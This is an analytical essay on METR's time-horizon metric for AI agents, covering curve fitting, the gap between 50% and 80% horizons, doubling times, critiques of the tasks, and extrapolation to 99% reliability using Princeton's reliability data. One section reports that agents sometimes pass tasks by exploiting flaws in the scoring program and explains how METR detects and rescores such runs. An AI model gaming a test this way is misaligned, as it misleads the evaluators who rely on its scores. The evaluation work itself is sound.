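METR starts with a set of tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. The set it adopted in January 2026, called Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest more than 20 hours.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. When METR has no reliable time for a task, it uses an estimate, typically from a researcher or another expert.

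Each model attempts every task about six to eight times. METR fits a curve to each model's results separately:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. It gives 80% when (t/h)^β is a quarter, so

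80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

and the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times the 80% horizon. This ratio depends only on the slope. It is 2 if β is 2, 4 if β is 1, and about 10 if β is 0.6.

For example, METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. The ratio between them is 5.5, which means β is about 0.8. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 succeeds on 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

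A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% success can also be much more likely to complete some two-hour tasks than others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

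### The two horizons for each model

The horizons below are based on METR's older set of 170 tasks. The 80% figures for Claude Opus 4, o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a running commentary on new results. All of these figures predate March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting.

| Model (older tasks, before the correction) | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
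|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min | 1 min | about 5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 26 min | 20 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |

The newer task set has more long tasks. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 55% longer on it than on the older set, and GPT-4's is 35% shorter, so horizons from the two tables shouldn't be plotted on one curve.

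| Model (newer tasks) | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 37 s | 5.7 | Before |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 3.6 min | 34 s | 6.4 | Before |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 min | 29 s | about 8 | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | After |
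| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 h | about 3 h | at least 5 | After |

The two rows for Opus 4.6 describe the same runs. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every model's curve too shallow. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon depends only on the slope, so this mistake made the ratio too large for every model.

If the estimates are taken at face value, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon was around five for most models up to GPT-5, roughly doubled with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and may have returned to five with Mythos Preview. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon rose by only a third. At the end of 2025, one could reasonably have concluded from those figures that agents were taking on longer tasks without becoming much more reliable.

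### How much of the gap comes from the fitted curve

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on a few failures at very easy tasks. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a person a minute, but models occasionally fail them. A 90% success rate where the curve predicts 99.9% makes the fit much worse, so the fitted curve ends up with a shallower slope, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

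In its March 2026 analysis, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon fell from about ten to less than five.

Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempt times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. If a task recorded as 30 minutes really takes three hours, a model that fails it appears to have failed a short task, which pulls the 80% horizon down. The longest recorded times are also more likely to be overestimates, and passing those tasks pushes the 50% horizon up.

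To estimate the size of these effects, METR added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error using several curves. The ratios below follow from its figures for Opus 4.6.

| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | Ratio with the recorded human times | Ratio after adjusting for errors in them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 10.3 | 6.0 |
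| Standard curve, with success capped at 99.5% | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Weibull curve, borrowed from survival statistics | 9.9 | 5.5 |
| Standard curve, with one slope for all models | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The 99.5% cap on the success rate keeps the failure rate from falling below 0.5%. METR based the cap on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time.

The last row assumes the ratio is the same for every model. METR tested each curve by leaving out one family of tasks, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing family. The version with a single slope for all models predicted best on both of METR's measures. So the data do not justify much confidence that any one model's slope differs from the others', even though the published horizons show large differences.

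The adjusted ratios aren't strictly comparable with GPT-4's 5.7, because the same adjustment would also raise older models' 80% horizons and so lower their ratios. METR also warns against relying on these adjustments. When METR added about as much error as the data already contain, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes more than doubled.

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon has probably stayed near five since GPT-4, and its apparent doubling in late 2025 and early 2026 looks mostly like an artefact. Mythos Preview's result can't confirm this, because its 50% horizon is only a lower bound. If its true 50% horizon were 30 hours, its ratio would be ten.

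### How fast the horizons double

In January 2026, METR published these doubling times for the 50% horizon of leading models.

| Models released | Older tasks | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimated doubling time is shorter on the newer tasks because they lowered the time-horizon estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. For models since 2023, the 95% interval for the doubling time on the newer tasks is 107 to 161 days. These figures predate the March correction, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. A 20% cut would lengthen the doubling time by about 5%, because there were six or seven doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

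METR says the trends at 50% and 80% success are "very similar", as they must be if the ratio between the two horizons is constant. Over the longest period, from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew at least 274-fold and the 80% horizon about 290-fold. Both doubled about every four and a half months over those roughly three years, although GPT-4's figures are from before the correction.

Doubling times over shorter periods vary widely. In the seven months between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled about every four months, while the 80% horizon grew at a rate that would double it in about 16 months. The 80% horizon then rose from 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 to about three hours for Mythos Preview in roughly five months, though some of that rise comes from the change of tasks and the correction.

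Some doublings of the time horizon also require more improvement than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that half-hour tasks are barely harder for models than tasks of a few minutes, and conclude that raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. A fast doubling time measured between three and 30 minutes is therefore a poor guide to the pace at longer horizons.

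METR extended its measurements on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. The longer tasks matter because growth had continued up to the longest tasks in the old set, where a levelling-off would have been hard to detect.

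The update also included tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The steady doubling therefore describes tasks with checkable answers, which developers can also use directly for reinforcement learning.

### Too few long tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more, and none takes over 30. Once a model passes many of the longest tasks, few remain that could put an upper limit on its horizon. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about five to 66 hours. METR researcher Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing a single task could have moved the model's estimate, then 14.5 hours, to about eight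 hours or about 20.

METR accepts the objection, and since May 2026 its tracker has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. But timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timothy Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to attempt one.

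### How long the tasks really take people

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the other 26. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticizes the measured times too. He points out that METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks, had about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, which rewarded slowness. METR also offered bonuses for finishing quickly, but Witkin still considers the sample too small and biased to represent software engineers in general.

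METR itself thinks its times are probably too long, for a different reason. The people it hires start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee or freelancer would, while a professional on the job already knows it.

These errors affect the horizons much more than the trend. If every recorded time were twice the true one, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time and the ratio between the horizons would not change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

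An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If only the strongest engineers finished the hardest tasks, METR's recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and both the doubling time and the ratio would be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

### Cheating and leaked answers

An agent sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches the runs for this by hand and with keywords and language models, then several people review the suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary. In January 2026 it also removed or rewrote some tasks that had confusing instructions or scoring errors, or were easy to cheat on. Reviewers may still miss some cheating, and near the limit of the task set a few missed cases could change a horizon by hours.

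Models may also have seen the answers in training. Most of METR's tasks longer than a minute come from a collection called HCAST. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's older set to public records and found public solutions for 11 of them. METR found a lower share in its newer set, where 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and about 15% of all tasks have public instructions and solutions.

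When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR concluded that the score was probably genuine and that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

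### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Witkin's main criticism is that the tasks are contrived. A program scores them, the agent interacts with nobody else, a single mistake seldom ruins the result, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. METR's 2025 paper listed these differences from real work and rated each task longer than a minute for "messiness". No model in that paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its headline result.

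METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. It says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a professional's eight-hour day of work, and that agents succeed substantially less often when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. It also reports similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but from very different starting points.

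Witkin's objection therefore weakens any reading of the horizon as a length of real work, but it doesn't undermine the trend on clean tasks. Agents' results on laboratories' own research support his objection. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, well after METR had measured horizons of 12 hours and more.

### Whether 50% is too low a bar

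When METR published its result for Mythos Preview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliability, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. It expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%.

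That expectation is based on a narrow range of success rates. A 50% success rate is 0.3 of a nine and an 80% success rate is 0.7, so both of METR's measurements are below the first nine, which is 90%.

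## What the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons says about higher reliability

Any 99% horizon worked out from METR's data depends on a curve drawn well beyond the measurements. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Statisticians call that chance the *hazard rate*. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each agent has a half-life, which is its 50% horizon, h:

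success rate = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a one-hour half-life completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. For an agent with half-life h, the horizon at success rate p is h × log₂(1/p).

| Success rate | Horizon as a share of h | If h is 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 3 h 13 min |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1 h 31 min |
| 99% | 1/69 | 8.7 min |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 52 s |

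At high reliability, the failure rate on a task of length t is close to 0.69 × t/h, where h is the 50% horizon, so each additional nine shortens the horizon tenfold. For the 99.9% horizon to reach the current length of the 99% horizon, h has to grow tenfold, which takes 3.3 doublings. METR's doubling time was seven months when Ord made the estimate, which gave about two years per nine.

Ord's model treats a long task as a chain of subtasks that must all succeed, as in the formula pⁿ, so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. If Ord is right, agents seldom recover from their mistakes. His curve has one adjustable parameter, compared with two in METR's, and he judged that it fitted about as well, though he hadn't run a formal comparison.

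### Why the measured gap is wider

In Ord's model, the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR measured 59 minutes and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, which Ord considered within the noise. The ratios published since then are mostly between about five and ten, and METR's attempts to correct for errors in the human completion times bring the highest down to five or six. So agents fail more short tasks, and complete more long ones, than Ord's model predicts from their 50% horizons.

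Hamilton (2026) described the flatter curve by adding a second number, k, to Ord's formula:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is the Weibull curve. When k is 1, it is the same as Ord's constant-hazard curve. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. Because the estimate was below 1 for every model, Ord gave up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that 99% horizons are probably shorter than his first model implied.

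A flat curve can also arise if some tasks are harder than others of the same length, so it doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its 50% horizon across all tasks is 91 minutes and its 80% horizon is 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.5, even though the hazard rate is constant within each task. On 20-minute tasks, the harder half accounts for 93% of the failures.

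Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any METR curve with a ratio of four or more could come from tasks with constant hazard rates, provided the rates differ enough between tasks. The same curve could also come from hazard rates that rise during each task. Measuring the curve more precisely wouldn't settle which explanation is right, but running each task several times can help.

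GPT-5's success on tasks near its horizon depends heavily on the task. If GPT-5 had a single half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes, it would succeed on 90-minute tasks 63% of the time and on three-hour tasks 40% of the time. With six runs per task, it would then both succeed and fail at least once on more than 93% of these tasks. METR found mixed results on only about a third. GPT-5 always solved another third and never solved the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, the tasks it never solved account for about two-thirds of its failures. Some of those may be faulty tasks, or tasks that it would solve on a later attempt.

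Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. If each task has a constant hazard rate, four runs are as risky as one run on a task four times as long, so this length should be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon, however much the rates differ between tasks. The measured length was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than that horizon. The results of repeated runs therefore agree more than in the example with two kinds of task, and hard cases cause even more of the failures.

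Zhao offers two explanations. The hazard rate may rise during a task, as it would if errors compounded, or difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a person needs. On METR's older tasks, repeated runs of all five leading models pointed this way. On the newer tasks, the result held for none of the ten leading models once Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. Zhao thinks a clear answer requires testing the same task at several lengths.

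### From horizon doublings to time per nine

METR's standard curve makes it possible to convert growth in the horizon into time per nine for tasks of a fixed length. On that curve, doubling the horizon raises the log-odds of success by the same amount as halving the length of the task. With a ratio of 5.2 between the horizons, the steps are:

1. The log-odds of success are 0 at 50% and 1.39 at 80%.
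2. Going from the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon shortens the task 5.2-fold, which is 2.38 halvings.
3. Each halving of the task, or doubling of the horizon, therefore adds 1.39/2.38 = 0.58 to the log-odds.
4. A nine is 2.30 units of log-odds, so it takes 2.30/0.58 = 4.0 doublings.
5. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a nine takes about 14 months.

For any ratio R and doubling time D,

time per nine = 1.66 × log₂R × D

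The 3.6 months is METR's 109-day estimate for models released since 2024, measured on its older tasks. The ratio of 5.2 comes from METR's fit with one slope for all models, and the ratio of 10.3 comes from fitting Claude Opus 4.6 with its own slope. The table also shows the Weibull curve's results for the same ratios.

| Curve | Ratio of 50% to 80% horizon | Doublings per nine | Months per nine, doubling every 3.6 months | Months per nine, doubling every 7 months |
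|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's half-life | 3.1 | 3.3 | 12 | 23 |
| METR's standard curve | 5.2 | 4.0 | 14 | 28 |
| METR's standard curve | 10.3 | 5.6 | 20 | 39 |
| Weibull | 5.2 | 4.8 | 17 | 34 |
| Weibull | 10.3 | 6.8 | 25 | 48 |

Over the whole period from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, the horizons doubled about every four and a half months. Using that rate would make the figures in the fourth column a quarter longer.

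Every row gives evenly spaced nines only because the calculation assumes a steady doubling time and a fixed slope. If the slope changes, the conversion can be very inaccurate. METR's original estimates imply that o3 fails 1.6% of one-minute tasks and Claude Opus 4.5, the newer and more capable model, fails 3.5%. The difference probably comes from the flatter slope fitted to Opus 4.5, not from a real loss of reliability.

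A wide gap between the horizons also doesn't prove that later nines will be slow. In the example with two kinds of task, suppose both hazard rates halve every 3.6 months. Then so does the failure rate on very short tasks, and each additional nine takes 12 months, as in Ord's model, even though the 50% horizon is 4.5 times the 80% horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian look at time per nine more directly by plotting the log-odds of success against release date for seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. A straight line would mean that each additional nine at that length takes as long as the last. But the points come from a curve fitted to all the tasks together, so the plot can't confirm the curve's predictions for the shortest tasks.

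### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

No data support any of these curves near 99% success. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. METR's curve and the Weibull can both match those numbers exactly, but Ord's can match only the first.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's half-life | 3 h 13 min | 8.7 min | 52 s |
| METR's standard curve | 2 h | 2.9 min | 12 s |
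| Weibull | 2 h | 1.5 min | 3 s |

Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's on 14 models, and each curve fitted seven models better. The two curves gave nearly the same horizons between 20% and 80% success, but differed by a factor of 10 to 100 at the highest success rates. Hamilton estimated that telling them apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

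METR (2026) said that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. If each range spans a factor of four, covering one minute to 16 hours takes five ranges and 1,500 tasks, more than six times as many as METR has. The tasks need to be diverse because a narrow set could miss the kind that an agent fails in real use.

The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1% to measure a 99% horizon. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon at zero. OpenAI's audits of coding tests found that between 16% and 34% of tasks were faulty.

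The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. METR acknowledges that, because this curve has only two adjustable numbers, a model can lower its 80% horizon by doing better on tasks it completes only 20% of the time. METR would prefer a more flexible curve for high success rates but has too few tasks to fit one.

The blog post *How to game the METR plot* shows how thin the data can be even near 50%. METR's older set had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range that leading models moved through in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six of the tasks between two and four hours. In reply, a METR employee fitted a different curve and still found exponential growth in the 50% horizon. The choice of curve therefore has little effect on that trend,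 though it greatly affects estimates of a 99% horizon.

### A floor that would not show at 50% or 80%

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same pace, with doubling times of 212 and 213 days in its original data. But a small, constant rate of mistakes would break the trend at 99% while barely affecting the 50% and 80% horizons.

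The same model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours on METR's curve. Suppose it also fails a fixed share of its runs at random, regardless of task length, by misreading an instruction or submitting an unfinished file.

| Runs ruined by slips | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 h | 2 h | 2.9 min | 12 s |
| 0.5% | 9 h 53 min | 1 h 57 min | 1.3 min | None |
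| 1% | 9 h 46 min | 1 h 53 min | None | None |

A 1% slip rate shortens the 50% and 80% horizons by no more than 6%. That is too small to detect, because METR's error margins for a single model are usually about a factor of two in each direction. If later models kept the same slip rate, their 50% and 80% horizons could go on doubling for years while the 99% horizon stayed at zero.

METR's expectation is therefore right only if slips become rarer as well. If slips decline more slowly than other failures, they will eventually cause most failures and determine how long each nine takes. If the slip rate halved once a year, each nine would then take 40 months, however fast the horizons grew.

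Agents sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them. In March, METR (2026) compared ways of fitting the data, and a fit that capped success at 99.5% predicted results on left-out tasks about as well as one with no cap. METR's results are therefore consistent with a 0.5% floor on the failure rate and with no floor. Failures on trivial tasks can also make the slope of METR's standard fit too flat, which would make the time per nine look longer at every level of reliability.

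Testing for slips is simpler than measuring a full 99% horizon, because it requires only very easy tasks. If a model completed 600 different trivial tasks without a failure, we could be 95% confident that its slip rate was below 0.5%.

### Comparing models with people at each length

A fixed threshold such as 99% may be the wrong standard if people don't reach it either. Ord estimated from METR's graph of human attempts that people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, people would have succeeded only 0.4% of the time at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. (Ord gives 6%, which is the figure for six hours.) One could instead define a model's horizon as the longest task on which it succeeds at least as often as people do.

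This measure is very sensitive to the slope of the curve. A curve of METR's form that passes through 50% at 1.5 hours and 20% at 12 hours has a slope β of 2/3. The table compares this curve with those of three hypothetical models, each with a 50% horizon of three hours.

| Model's slope β | Ratio of 50% to 80% horizon | Longest task on which it matches people | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 22 hours | 65 s |
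| 0.8 | 5.7 | 96 hours | 35 s |
| 0.7 | 7.2 | 3.1 million hours | 15 s |

The ratios are all within the range METR has published. The model with the flattest curve does best against people but has the shortest 99% horizon, so models can improve relative to people while becoming less reliable on short tasks.

The result depends just as much on the human data. If the people had a 50% horizon of three hours instead of 1.5, with the same slope, all three models would match them only up to three hours. Such an error is plausible, since METR says that the people it hired often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Ord suggests that the slow decline in human success may come from pooling people of different ability, since the strongest would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

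METR's human curve is also a poor standard for reliability. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because failure has serious consequences and mistakes are hard to spot. On the curve through Ord's two points, people reach 98% only on tasks shorter than 16 seconds.

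## Whether agents become more consistent as they become more accurate

Running the same tasks several times on successive models can show whether slips are becoming rarer as fast as other failures. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University did this with 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Their data support this more clearly on one of their two benchmarks than on the other.

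### What the Princeton group tested

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. GAIA, the larger benchmark, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. τ-bench simulates a customer-service desk where the agent books, changes, cancels or refunds flights, and a run succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The Princeton group used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong reference answers or ambiguous instructions.

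They split reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the group measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost about the same | Several runs of each task (five, according to the paper) |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with reworded instructions, tool faults and changed data formats | Success rate under each change, divided by the normal rate and capped at 1 |
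| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | GPT-4o reads the record of each run |

The overall score is the average of the first three. The group kept safety separate because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

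An overall score of 0.85 can't be converted into nines. Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure or which tasks and conditions an agent will meet. But some of their separate measures can be converted into failure rates.

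### Outcome consistency

The measure most relevant to nines is *outcome consistency*, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. Each task scores from 0, if the agent solves it half the time, to 1, if the agent always succeeds or always fails.

An earlier version of the paper used a consistency formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so a task solved four times out of five scored the same as one solved half the time. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's public dashboard, explains the mistake. The formula compared an estimate of the variance, scaled up to allow for the small number of runs, with the largest variance possible at that success rate. For pass-or-fail results, the estimate exceeds that limit unless every run has the same result, so the formula produced a negative score and reset it to zero. Four successes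 out of five now score 0.36.

Even the corrected score counts consistent failure as highly as consistent success. In the GAIA results on Princeton's dashboard, *Benchmark*, the least accurate agent solved 12.9% of tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.84. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 79.2% and also scored 0.84. As models go from failing almost every task to solving half and then most of them, the score can fall before it rises. This may also partly explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

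Two other measures are pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries, and pass^k, the chance of success in all k tries. For a single task with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. With p = 0.8 and five tries, pass@k is 99.97% and pass^k is 33%. Pass@k matters to someone who can recognise a good answer and discard the rest, and pass^k matters to someone who leaves the agent to work unsupervised.

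### Mixed results on τ-bench

Task counts can be worked out from the τ-bench scores, which fit three runs per task rather than the five the paper describes. With three runs, every task with mixed results scores 1/9, so the average shows how many such tasks there were. The Gemini figures below are calculated from Princeton's *Provider*, the dashboard's page on Google's models. The OpenAI figures are calculated from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning, and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

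| Agent | Released | Failed runs, of 78 | Tasks with mixed results, of 26 | Tasks failed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 31 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 16 | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 22 | 10 | 1 to 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 14 | 6 | 1 or 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 32 | 8 | 6 to 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 15 | 4 | 3 |

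GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 tasks in all three runs, about as many as GPT-5.2 solved at least once. Nearly all of its improvement came from tasks that GPT-5.2 always failed, while the number of tasks with mixed results across runs fell only from six to five. Google's Pro models improved mainly on tasks with mixed results. With only 26 tasks, one or two results could change either pattern.

The failure rate fell from 40% to 21% between the two OpenAI models, a halving time of about four and a half months. The halving time was about 12 months for Google's Flash models and 17 for its Pro models.

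τ-bench's faulty tasks also behaved differently from what one might expect. A wrong answer key should make an agent fail every time, so that the task looks like a hard case. An older edition of the dashboard, which still used the first formula, has results for GPT-5.2 at extra-high reasoning effort on both versions of the benchmark. Under that formula, outcome consistency was simply the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. In Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model succeeded in 67.7% of runs, and the runs agreed on 14 of the 26 tasks. In Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*, it succeeded in 51.6%, and the runs agreed on 22 of all 50 tasks.

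If both sets of figures come from the same runs, the model passed 34% of its runs on the 24 faulty tasks, and all runs had the same outcome on only eight of those tasks. Failures on faulty tasks can therefore look like slips too, probably because an agent interprets ambiguous instructions differently from one run to the next.

### Slips on GAIA

GAIA has enough tasks for a finer calculation, the chance that an agent fails a task it has just solved. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the chance that one run succeeds and the next fails is p(1 − p). Outcome consistency, C, is the average of (2p − 1)², which equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so the average of p(1 − p) is (1 − C)/4. Estimating p from only five runs understates this average, so it has to be multiplied by 5/4. Dividing the result by the success rate gives the chance of failing a task just solved.

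| Agent | Failure rate on GAIA | A run fails and another succeeds | Failure rate on a task just solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.8% | 13.1% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.2% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.5% | 8.4% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.8% | 5.3% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.3% | 8.4% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.8% | 5.0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.5% | 5.0% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.7% | 5.0% | 7% |

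If GAIA tasks also had only three runs each, the values in the last two columns would be a fifth higher. Small differences in the table, such as the one between 13.1% and 12.5%, are within random error.

The third column measures slips, and it supports Rabanser and colleagues' conclusion. Slips fell less than other failures in all four pairs, and hardly at all between the OpenAI models or the Anthropic ones. In Google's two pairs, other failures halved every nine or ten months, while slips halved about every 16 or 17. At that pace, cutting slips tenfold would take about four and a half years.

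The last column is more encouraging. An agent's chance of failing a task it had just solved halved between the two OpenAI models and fell by more than half in each Google pair. Someone who tested an agent on a task before relying on it for that task would have seen a real improvement, except with Anthropic's models.

Slips may also fall faster later on, once fewer hard cases remain to turn into slips. When a better model starts to solve a task that older models always failed, it often succeeds only some of the time at first.

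### Confidence, rules and rewording

Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its average success, improved most clearly. On τ-bench it rose from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 to 0.89 for GPT-5.5, where 1 is a perfect match. But on GAIA it fell from 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for its successor, Opus 4.7, because Opus 4.7's stated confidence was consistently too low.

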